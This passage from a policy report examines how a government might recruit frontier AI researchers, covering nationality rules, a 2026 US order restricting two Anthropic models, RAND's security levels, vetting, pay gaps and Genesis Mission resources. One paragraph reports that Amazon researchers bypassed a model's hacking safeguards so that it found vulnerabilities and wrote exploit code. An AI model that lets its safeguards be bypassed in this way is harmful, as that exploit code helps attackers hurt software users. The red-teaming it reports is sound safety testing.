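There is also evidence that loose rules let know-how leave the country. In September 2022 Strider Technologies, an American company that sells intelligence about such risks, published *The Los Alamos Club*, which identified 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021 and later did research in China. Some of that research was on hypersonic missiles, submarines and warheads designed to penetrate deep underground. Fifteen of the scientists had been permanent staff, and Chinese government programmes had recruited 13 of those. At least one had held a Q clearance.

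Strider did not show that these people took classified information. Many had been visiting or postdoctoral researchers, whom a laboratory expects to move on. The total comes to about five a year, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many Chinese scientists stayed in the United States. But the cases do show how a government laboratory can train people for a rival without anyone breaking a rule, because a scientist who has run experiments at Los Alamos for three years can take that experience to a university in Shenzhen.

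Eleven Republican senators, led by Tom Cotton, made a similar argument in January 2026. They wrote to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had been approved in recent years for access to the national laboratories. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they asked for a complete ban on Chinese nationals at the laboratories, to protect the Genesis Mission.

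Approval for access is much less than a clearance. The national laboratories do much unclassified research, and a visitor may come for a few days to use an X-ray source. The reported parts of the letter do not state how many of the 3,200 worked on AI or passed anything on. The senators' more general argument is harder to answer. They say the Chinese state can compel its citizens to hand over what they have learned, and that vetting cannot reliably identify Communist Party members. If they are right, an honest person could pass every check and still become a risk later.

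A ban would remove that risk at the laboratories. But Chinese researchers at AI companies would keep their jobs, and the public project could not recruit some of the people whose knowledge it was meant to contain.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government applied a nationality rule to a frontier AI company for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to selected organisations.

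The Commerce Department's order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model without a licence, whether they lived abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was disabling both models for every customer. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

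The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had found several software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

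Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. It often sends companies private letters requiring a licence to deal with particular customers, usually for chip equipment going to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls an order covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

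In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as certain trusted organisations and their foreign staff, from the rule for Mythos 5, but left the rule for Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the department withdrew all the restrictions, including those on deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

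The order shows that Washington can restrict foreign researchers at a private company within hours, without moving anyone into a public laboratory. A nationality rule can also affect the company's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them that a foreign employee might unknowingly use a restricted model through a sales or programming tool that sends requests to it automatically. Officials exempted Anthropic's foreign staff before the general withdrawal, which suggests that they saw a difference between the company's vetted employees and the public, or that the company badly needed those employees back at work.

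The shutdown is weaker evidence that a laboratory could not apply such a rule. Anthropic had to cut everyone off because it could not sort a huge number of customers by nationality over a weekend. An employer already holds immigration papers for its own staff, so it could exclude foreign employees from a project much more easily. It would then find out how much work it could do without them. Anthropic has published no figures on this, and 18 days is too short to tell whether anyone would resign.

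The order restricted the use of two finished models, so it also did not test whether nationality rules keep know-how from spreading. The foreign employees who had helped build the models still knew how they had done it. The stated danger was that outsiders would misuse the models, and a better filter helped end the dispute.

Researchers may still take the order as a warning. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. If the government revived the proposal, foreign researchers would have a strong reason to work in another country.

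### RAND's five levels and the people they cover

One answer to these problems is to apply the strictest rules to very few people. The Centre for Future Generations based its plan on RAND's five-level security scale, which comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report led by Sella Nevo. The report also estimates how large an attack each level should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the attack |
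|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

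A level 5 attacker could recruit employees while its engineers tampered with equipment on its way to the laboratory. Even against such an attacker, only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules, because most employees don't need to be able to read or copy the full model's weights. Nevo told AI Frontiers that making the whole staff work in sealed rooms, which people often assume would be necessary, was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". He also thought a project would need level 5 security only if a highly capable rival such as China made stealing from it a top priority.

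This would help recruitment a great deal. A laboratory might require clearances for 30 people who could copy the weights and hire everyone else from any country. But while a laboratory can restrict access to the weights, the people who use a training method have to know it. A researcher who never touches the weights may still know why the last three training runs failed, and companies pay for that kind of knowledge. Nevo's answer works well if the main fear is theft of a finished model, but stopping methods from spreading would require applying the rules to many more people.

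### Vetting by risk

Just Security proposes a compromise based on existing practice in aerospace and chipmaking. Companies in those industries write technology control plans, which set out who may see what, and screen employees according to the harm each could cause. At an AI company, most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official watch lists. People who used unreleased models, or tested whether models could help with hacking or weapons, would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation.

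In a laboratory of 500 people, the last group might have 20 and the middle one 80, so the other 400 would hardly notice the system. The company would also record what staff asked its models and what the models produced, because a powerful model can generate controlled information that was never stored in a file.

The best argument for this approach is that nationality is a poor guide to who will leak. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who both spied at Los Alamos, were born in New York. Edward Snowden was an American citizen with a clearance when he took NSA files in 2013. The agency then began treating every employee as a possible risk and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Such controls work against disloyal citizens, whom a citizenship rule would let in.

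Arms export law offers a precedent. In some cases it lets companies abroad screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of excluding them by nationality. These contacts include regular travel to the country, business ties there, and continuing contact with its agents or nationals. Many recent immigrants from China phone their parents and visit them every year, so a strict version of this test could exclude nearly as many people as a ban on Chinese nationals. A looser version would rely on an investigator's judgment about which contacts mattered, and that judgment can be badly wrong, as it was in the Lee case.

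Risk-based vetting would not remove the need for licences. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to work with military technology, so Just Security proposes excluding them from some weapons-related tests but letting them use the models for other work.

A public laboratory might be able to vet researchers better than a company can. California law lets job applicants see reports that outside investigators write about them, which makes companies reluctant to commission counterintelligence checks. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 told security agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting, and government investigators could keep sensitive findings to themselves. But if companies can get this help without giving up their staff, better vetting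 becomes a weaker reason to move researchers into public jobs.

### China's limits on travel

China has reportedly tried to contain know-how by discouraging researchers from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The guidance was not a formal ban, but people who did go had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

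Both reports rely on unnamed sources and describe pressure on selected people, so they do not show how many Chinese researchers face such limits. The American government could not easily copy the practice because, although it can require clearance holders to report foreign travel, it cannot take away its scientists' passports to stop them from accepting jobs abroad.

If American rules pushed Chinese researchers out, some would go to Canada or Europe, but given these reports, those who returned to China might find it hard to leave again. Even if the United States later invited them back, it would have lost their work and given their know-how to its main rival.

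## Public pay compared with pay at AI companies

Even a researcher who could get a clearance in a few weeks would have to take a large pay cut. The highest ordinary salary in the US civil service is about a fifteenth of what OpenAI's London staff received on average in 2025.

### Current pay side by side

The General Schedule for federal civil servants caps pay at $197,200 in 2026. In the Washington pay table from OPM, the government's personnel office, the top grade reaches that cap at the sixth of its ten steps, so the last four steps bring no rise. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, also uses broader pay bands, but its *Special Pay Tables* (2026) have the same cap.

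Senior executives can earn up to $228,000, and the top rate for cabinet-level officials is $253,100, according to the White House (2025). Agencies can request "critical position pay" for a post that needs exceptional expertise, but the cabinet-level rate is normally the limit.

The contractors that run the national laboratories set their employees' salaries, but federal law limits how much of one person's pay they can charge to the government. The limit was $646,000 in 2024. Most laboratory staff earn far less than that.

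Britain's AI Security Institute offers salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. About half of the top salary is a "technical allowance" on which it makes no pension contribution, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, advertised a permanent AI research post in 2026 at £96,000 to £115,000 (Alan Turing Institute, 2026).

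AI companies pay their staff mostly in shares. In 2025, 110 employees at OpenAI's British arm received £87 million in wages and £168 million in shares, according to a Chinese report on its accounts (凤凰网, *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星*, 2026). Across the whole company, about 4,000 staff received an average of $1.5 million each in shares that year (Fortune, 2026). At Anthropic, employees cost over $100,000 each per month by November 2026 (Hale, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, 2026).

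The table converts pounds at $1.32.

| Employer or pay scheme | Salary | Shares | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US General Schedule, top rate, 2026 | $197,200 | None | $197,200 |
| US senior executives, top rate, 2026 | $228,000 | None | $228,000 |
| US critical position pay, normal limit, 2026 | $253,100 | None | $253,100 |
| US national laboratories, most the government normally reimburses, 2024 | $646,000 | None | $646,000 |
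| UK AI Security Institute, top rate, 2026 | $191,000 | None | $191,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, AI research post, 2026 | $127,000–152,000 | None | $127,000–152,000 |
| OpenAI in London, average, 2025 | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI worldwide, average, 2025 | – | $1.5 million | Over $1.5 million |
| Anthropic, average, 2026 | – | – | Over $1.2 million |

The company figures are averages for all staff, including people in sales and administration. Researchers are the highest-paid staff at OpenAI's London office, so its average understates their pay. However, the value of shares in a private company is partly a guess, and employees can sell them only when the company arranges it. Even so, OpenAI's London staff would have earned over five times the AI Security Institute's top salary from wages alone.

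The gap is also growing. Average pay at OpenAI in London rose from £1.1 million in 2024 to £2.3 million in 2025. The British institute's top salary was £145,000 in both its 2025 advert, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, and its 2026 advert. It raised the basic salary by £5,835 but cut the allowance by the same amount, so the only gain was a slightly larger pension.

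CERN has its own pay scale and offers no shares, but its staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, so a CERN salary is worth more than the same salary at a university. A new international laboratory might copy this exemption.

### Typical packages and famous offers

Public discussion of AI pay often starts from Meta's reported signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) describes conflicting accounts of these bonuses in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Sam Altman said that Meta was making such offers, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that they were real. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said that the figure combined several kinds of pay. A package worth $100 million over four years, partly in shares that depend on staying, is still extraordinary, but the employee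 does not receive it all on joining.

华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes a pay pyramid at Chinese AI companies, based largely on interviews with recruiters and employees. At the top, a handful of people on each company's model team earn at least 100 million yuan (about $15 million) a year. Each large company pays another 10 to 20 people more than $1.5 million, and a few dozen of the best new graduates about $750,000 or more. Ordinary researchers, the largest group, earn about $300,000 to $450,000. Even they earn more than the top of the US General Schedule, although living costs are generally lower in China.

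One recruiter told the outlet that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model. The estimate is informal, and recruiters profit when talent is scarce, but it suggests that a government might need to match the highest offers for only hundreds of people and could pay everyone else much less.

宁明亮Seerning argues that a company bids for a frontier AI researcher according to what it would lose if a rival hired them, so the highest offers depend on how much companies can spend as well as on talent. If investors stopped financing new data centres, these offers would fall and a public laboratory could recruit for less money, but the race for talent would then be slowing even without public hiring.

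High pay doesn't guarantee that people stay. 宁明亮Seerning cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. In the same count, Anthropic's researchers had a median stay of only 0.8 years, but mostly because rapid hiring had expanded its research staff by about 150%. Meta's losses are harder to attribute to growth, and they suggest that a government matching company pay could still lose many of the people it hired.

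### What 500 researchers would cost

Paying 500 frontier researchers $2 million each, which is less than the average at OpenAI in London, would cost a public laboratory $1 billion a year. Paying them at the top of the General Schedule would cost $99 million.

A billion dollars is a lot by the standards of public AI research. The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, has been spending more than $700 million a year on AI. Britain set up its frontier AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, with £100 million, enough to pay these 500 people for about seven weeks. But Congress gave the Energy Department's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the national laboratories, about $8.2 billion for 2024, so the researchers would cost 12% of that office's budget. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres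 and other investments in 2026, or about $1 billion every half-day.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that keeping hundreds of AI security specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive for federal budgets and probably impossible under existing pay limits. The pay limits are the stronger objection, because Congress could provide $1 billion if it thought the project important, but no ordinary civil service post could pay $2 million, whatever the agency's budget.

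The rules are looser at the national laboratories. The 2013 law that set the reimbursement limit lets the head of an agency make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills the agency needs. The energy secretary could try to use this exception to approve much higher pay without a new law. The contractor could also pay the excess from its own funds, though it would have little reason to pay $1.35 million a year for each of 500 people.

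Politics might be a bigger obstacle than the law. The president's salary is $400,000. A weapons designer who had worked at Los Alamos for 25 years might also reasonably object to a 28-year-old in the next building earning ten times as much as they did. If the laboratory raised everyone's pay to avoid resentment, it would cost far more than $1 billion.

Money becomes the main obstacle if the government has to match the most famous offers. Five hundred packages of $100 million, spread over four years, would cost $12.5 billion a year, more than the budget of the Office of Science. Government hiring would also push up the companies' offers, so even the $2 million estimate could soon be too low.

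### Hiring routes outside the ordinary scales

Most of the special hiring routes that the Institute for Law & AI examined speed up hiring rather than raise pay. They suit the short crisis appointments the institute had in mind, but a plan to slow the talent race would need people to stay for years.

| Route | Who can pay | Main limit for hiring company researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | The lending institution, the agency or both | For-profit companies cannot lend staff |
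| Expert or consultant | The agency, up to about $163,000 in 2025, or the person's usual employer if the person waives government pay | Cannot do the work of regular employees |
| Schedule A appointment | The agency, normally on the General Schedule | Some appointments last no more than 60 days a year |
| Special government employee status | The agency, and the usual employer can keep paying as well | No more than 130 days' work expected in a year |

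The Intergovernmental Personnel Act's exclusion of for-profit companies also applies to public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which have a social purpose written into their charters but can still make a profit. A researcher may be able to get round this by resigning from Anthropic, joining a non-profit such as Redwood Research, and going to a federal agency three months later, because a lending institution has to have employed the person for only 90 days. The salary could be whatever the non-profit could afford, including money from a philanthropist. This would take the researcher off a company's payroll, as the proposal intends. But the assignment could last at most four years before a compulsory year back at the non-profit, and a donor with interests in AI could end up paying the people who test AI companies.

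Schedule A is a group of exceptions to normal federal hiring rules. The Institute for Law & AI values its flexibility because the Office of Personnel Management can create a new category for AI specialists without going to Congress. That might speed up hiring, but the specialists would normally still be paid on the General Schedule.

Special government employee status is a legal category rather than a way of being hired. An agency can give it to people it expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. They can keep collecting their usual salary even on days when the government also pays them, so the government doesn't have to match that salary. An OpenAI researcher could spend two days a week at a government laboratory on full OpenAI pay. The government would get valuable advice at little cost, but the researcher would still work for OpenAI.

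### How conflict-of-interest rules treat company shares

Under US criminal law, federal employees cannot take part in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The rule also covers matters that would affect the finances of a spouse or of any company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. Share options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date, count as financial interests from the day a person receives them, even if that person could still lose them by leaving the company.

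An Anthropic engineer who joined the government's AI testing centre with $10 million in Anthropic shares could not help test Claude, because a bad result might lower the share price. She might not be able to test OpenAI's models either, since a bad result for OpenAI could help Anthropic. The exemption for small holdings in listed companies covers only $15,000 in matters that involve the company directly, or 180 shares at Anthropic's November offer price. She could perhaps keep her shares and study freely available models, but the government would make much less use of what she knows about the newest ones.

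Selling the shares would solve this, and tax rules can make selling more attractive. If the government requires a regular employee to sell, it can issue a certificate that lets the employee postpone capital gains tax by moving the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. Henry Paulson sold roughly $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares under this provision when he became treasury secretary in 2006. An early Anthropic employee whose shares had risen greatly in value could postpone a large tax bill in the same way, but special government employees cannot get these certificates.

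Shares that an employee has not yet fully earned are more difficult, because the employee normally loses them on leaving. A company might offer to release them early when the employee leaves, but for a regular federal employee, accepting them could break the rule against outside payment for government work. Special government employees are exempt from that rule, but they must still stay out of matters that affect their shares.

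These conflict-of-interest rules largely don't apply to contractors, so a national laboratory could probably hire a researcher who owns company shares more easily than an agency could. The laboratory would need its own conflict rules, since someone with $10 million in Anthropic would be just as tempted to protect the company there as at an agency.

The rules also do little to stop know-how from reaching companies. Former federal employees can never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on. A researcher therefore cannot lobby the testing centre about an evaluation she carried out there, but she can join a company and use what she learned.

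### Lower pay in exchange for freedom to publish

Governments and universities have long recruited scientists for less than companies pay, partly by letting them publish. The economist Scott Stern tried to measure the value of this freedom in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He asked biologists with doctorates about all their job offers and compared the offers each person had received, because the best scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom, which would make a comparison between people misleading. Offers that allowed publication paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less.

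His sample was small, and companies that let biologists publish may have been better places to work in other ways too. Even taken at face value, the discount is far too small to close the pay gap in AI. A researcher who could earn $2 million at a secretive company might accept $1.5 million for the freedom to publish. To accept $197,200, she would have to value the rest of the job at another $1.3 million a year.

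A secret government laboratory would lose even the advantage of letting researchers publish. On Stern's figures, an employer that forbids publication has to pay 25% to 33% more to remain equally attractive. The British institute does not seem to pay extra for secrecy. Its 2026 advert offers opportunities to publish, while the 2025 advert in IT Jobs Watch required a security clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, a much more intrusive check. Both adverts gave the same maximum pay of £145,000.

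AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher who moved from one to a closed public laboratory might lose little freedom. But the company pays her well in return for keeping its secrets. A public laboratory that offered low pay and required secrecy would have to attract her with the importance of the work, and perhaps with access to computing power. That can be enough for some people, as it was at Los Alamos during the Second World War, when rival offers were rare and nobody else could build the bomb.

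An open laboratory could recruit researchers who dislike company secrecy by letting them publish, but it would still have to pay most of the market rate.

### New doctorates and people who said no

New PhD graduates would be cheaper to recruit than established frontier researchers, but few of them enter government. Stanford University's annual AI Index tracks where new AI PhDs go to work, using a survey of North American computer science departments. The share going to industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022, while the share going to universities fell from about 42% to about 20%. Government's share has recently been around 1%.

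Pay is not the only reason so few new AI PhDs enter government. The Institute for Law & AI cites a White House figure that 59% of the AI-related doctorates American universities awarded in 2022 went to non-citizens. Few of them could easily take a federal job. If none of them did, a government share of 1% among all graduates would mean that about 2.4% of the graduates who were US citizens entered government, which is still very low.

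Doctoral students and new postdoctoral researchers usually hold no company shares, so a laboratory could hire them without a dispute over conflicts of interest. It could also train them in secure work from the start. Hiring them would probably do little to slow the talent race for several years, because companies compete hardest for people who have already trained frontier models.

Some people turn down jobs at AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Bharat Chandar of Stanford warn that society could lose the expertise to govern what the companies build as professors and students leave to join them. Both are policy scholars, so their choice is weak evidence about people who train models. They also say that the companies offer researchers more than salary. Company researchers use models months ahead of those available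 to the public, and at OpenAI the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day of human labour.

Frontier researchers who refuse one AI company's offer often stay at another. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of his colleagues had turned Meta down because they cared more about Anthropic's mission. He had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible for a company founded by people worried about AI safety. That concern may not make such researchers easier for a government to recruit, because many already believe that their present job is the best way to make AI safe. Refusals can also be temporary. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion in 2025, a figure that Meta disputed. He joined Meta that October.

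### After Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values the shares underlying employees' options and stock units at $232.5 billion, which is about $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. The options had an average exercise price of $2.91, so the cost of exercising them hardly changes the total.

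The average is misleading because the earliest employees hold so much. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and that 600 held more than $100 million. By these estimates, the median employee had about $10 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives a lower count of at least 400 people with $100 million or more. All these figures are estimates of paper wealth before tax, and they may include shares that employees have not yet earned.

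This wealth could make public service much easier to afford. Someone with $10 million could draw 3% of it a year, or $300,000 before tax, which is more than any General Schedule salary. For an early employee with $100 million, the difference between $200,000 and $2 million a year might hardly matter. A government trying to recruit such people should probably focus less on pay and more on deciding what it would let them do.

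The public listing also makes the conflict-of-interest rules easier to satisfy, because employees can now sell their shares on a stock exchange. But Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell only up to 10% on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. A person with $10 million in shares would therefore have to keep more than half of them well into 2027, and could not work on most matters involving Anthropic until then.

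A researcher who no longer needs a salary can also retire, fund a charity or start a company, and a new AI company would add another bidder to the talent race. Many will stay for shares they have not yet earned or because they enjoy the work. Fore notes that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. If it has succeeded, its staff may be willing to give up a fortune for a good enough reason, but they may also want to keep working there after they become rich.

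## Government computing and scientific data as a draw

Researchers who no longer need a salary may choose their next job based on the work it lets them do. A government could try to attract them with very large computers and scientific records that no company owns. The United States already offers both through its Genesis Mission, so there is some evidence of who responds to such an offer.

### What AI professionals say they want

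The most relevant survey is six years old and had few replies. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, a CSET study, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked people with AI skills at American companies about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and got 160 replies, or 4%. About 38% of respondents felt positive about such work, nearly 40% were neutral and the rest felt negative.

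Only 78 people answered the question about what would attract them. They chose interesting problems most often, and a smaller majority chose access to unique resources. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the true share who care about unique resources could easily be below half, even if the people who replied were typical.

The question was also about grants and contracts, which people can work on without leaving their company, so those who wanted to use the Pentagon's data would not necessarily take a government job to get it. Willingness also depended heavily on the purpose of the work. In the survey, 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42% for equipping American soldiers with augmented-reality headsets. A public laboratory working on AI safety might appeal to more people than a weapons laboratory,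 though the survey did not ask about AI safety laboratories.

People who liked the idea of defence work were more likely than its opponents to worry about security clearances and under-resourced projects. This suggests that good computers could help a government recruit people already willing to work for it, but would do little to persuade those who object to its work.

Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, surveyed 254 people who had recently completed AI doctorates at leading American universities, with a response rate of 11%. Respondents ranked access to computing and data among the least important of nine factors in choosing a job, well behind good colleagues and the freedom to pursue their own research. They thought government jobs offered better computing and data than small companies did, but worse than large ones. About 31% would consider a government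 job, compared with 68% for a large company. Fewer than one in five had ever heard from a government recruiter, so some respondents may never have thought about working for the government.

Both surveys took place before ChatGPT and the bidding for talent that followed it. In another CSET survey, of more than 400 AI researchers, more people said their projects were limited by talent than by computing. Most academics did not think a lack of computing would make them leave for industry, but the heaviest users of computing were the most worried about having too little. Frontier researchers are among the heaviest users, so computing probably matters more to them than these averages suggest, though they already have a great deal of it.

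Researchers' job moves would be better evidence than their stated preferences. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked academic publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. They describe AI research moving from universities towards companies with a lot of computing power. Those companies also pay far more, so it is hard to tell how many people moved for the computing power.

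A more recent survey by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, found that pay had the most influence on whether AI professionals would seriously consider a job offer, with 38% choosing it. Job security, which governments have traditionally been good at providing, was very important to about 70% of respondents, but only 48% were very satisfied with theirs.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads it, and all 17 national laboratories take part.

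The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) set out the Genesis Mission's first goals in February, which range from designing new materials to planning the electricity grid. By the summer there were 33 goals. More than 15 agencies had joined, with about $5 billion of research spending between them, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, thinks the mission has too many goals, and points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the executive order compares it, had only one.

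The main shared resource is the American Science Cloud, which connects the laboratories' computers, data and AI models so that researchers can use them through one service. The first round of funding gave 342 organisations access. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories among them. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, laboratories 87 and companies 19.

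The call for proposals drew the largest response in the department's history, which is good evidence that scientists want these resources. But the winners keep their existing jobs, and most of the awards are too small to cover a frontier researcher's pay. A typical first-phase team gets between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months. At $2 million a year, one researcher would cost $1.5 million over that period, twice the largest of these awards.

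In October the department announced 12 larger second-phase awards, worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each for up to three years. One went to a team led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, which will build a computer simulation of its experimental fusion device (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Others went to universities such as Harvard and MIT. Awards of this size could pay for a few frontier researchers, but the teams also need physicists, chemists and engineers.

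### How the laboratories' computers compare

In February, Gil told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that there was a "massive" gap between the computing power scientists could use and what the laboratories had (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). The Department of Energy is trying to close the gap with several new machines.

The largest is Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). A smaller Argonne machine, Equinox, is designed to have 10,000 of the same chips. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* noted that Solstice had no date. Oak Ridge National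 Laboratory in Tennessee is getting Lux, an AI system developed with the chipmaker AMD, and Discovery, the successor to its Frontier supercomputer. Los Alamos will have two more, Mission and Vision, which will use a newer generation of Nvidia chips, according to NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons.

The largest company data centre, Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's AI company, is much bigger than any of these. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the site's computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. A Blackwell chip and its share of the surrounding server need roughly 1.7 kilowatts, the figure used in the comparison below.

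| Machine | Blackwell chips | Approximate power | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | 10,000 | 17 megawatts | 2% |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 170 megawatts | 18% |

Solstice would still be large enough for serious work on frontier models. If its chips ran at a third of their top speed, a reasonable rate for training, the whole machine could repeat GPT-4's training in about three days. It would need about five months to reach 10^27 operations, the level at which Forethought's draft treaty would require international approval. Even if a government reserved Solstice for one laboratory, though, the researchers there would not have enough computing power to keep up with companies that run thousands of experiments before each big training run and then serve the finished model to millions of customers.

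The current plan is to share the machines. If the department divided Solstice equally among the 297 projects in the Genesis Mission's first year, each would get about 340 chips. That would be a big improvement for many university groups, but a frontier researcher at OpenAI or Google would see it as a step down. More government computing would therefore mainly attract academics rather than the companies' staff.

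The companies are also spending far more. In its 2027 budget request, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office that would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. IFP reported in mid-2026 that the House had signalled it would not provide the extra money. For 2026, the four largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly 600 times the amount requested. IFP suggests the department might do better to coordinate computing owned by others than to compete with it.

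### Data that would be hard to replace

The laboratories have a stronger claim to offer something unique in their data. Some of their records would be very expensive to produce again. The United States ended explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so its measurements come from a fixed set of explosions. Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashed atomic nuclei together, finished its last run in February 2026. Researchers there had already used 300 petabytes (300 million gigabytes) of its data to develop an AI model of nuclear and particle physics.

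| Records | What they can help with | How a company researcher might use them |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and neutron measurements | Designing new materials | By joining a Genesis project |
| Operating data from fusion experiments | Designing and running fusion plants | By joining a Genesis project |
| Particle collisions | Basic physics and running accelerators | By working with a laboratory team |
| Nuclear tests and weapons research | Maintaining weapons and tracing nuclear material | With a clearance, if the records are classified |

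Many of these records need years of preparation before a model can learn from them. The Advanced Light Source at Berkeley, which produces intense X-rays for studying materials, leads SYNAPS-I, a project that combines X-ray and neutron research. *American Science and Security Cloud* describes this work as part of the Genesis platform. The department is also digitising eight decades of nuclear records, including handwritten notes and photographs. Gil told a House committee that "the data is the heart of the equation" (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

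Gil looks for problems with "good data scaling laws", meaning a model keeps improving as it grows and learns from more data. He said the results of Brookhaven's physics model met this test. Someone who wants to build AI for physics or materials science might well join a laboratory to work on such a model.

But companies rarely compete over these models. General-purpose models learn mainly from text, computer code and images, and are then trained on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Data on how gold nuclei break apart would do very little to improve a model's programming, so a company can build an excellent language model without the laboratories' measurements. IFP notes that many of the Genesis challenges need specially built models because an ordinary language model would not be enough.

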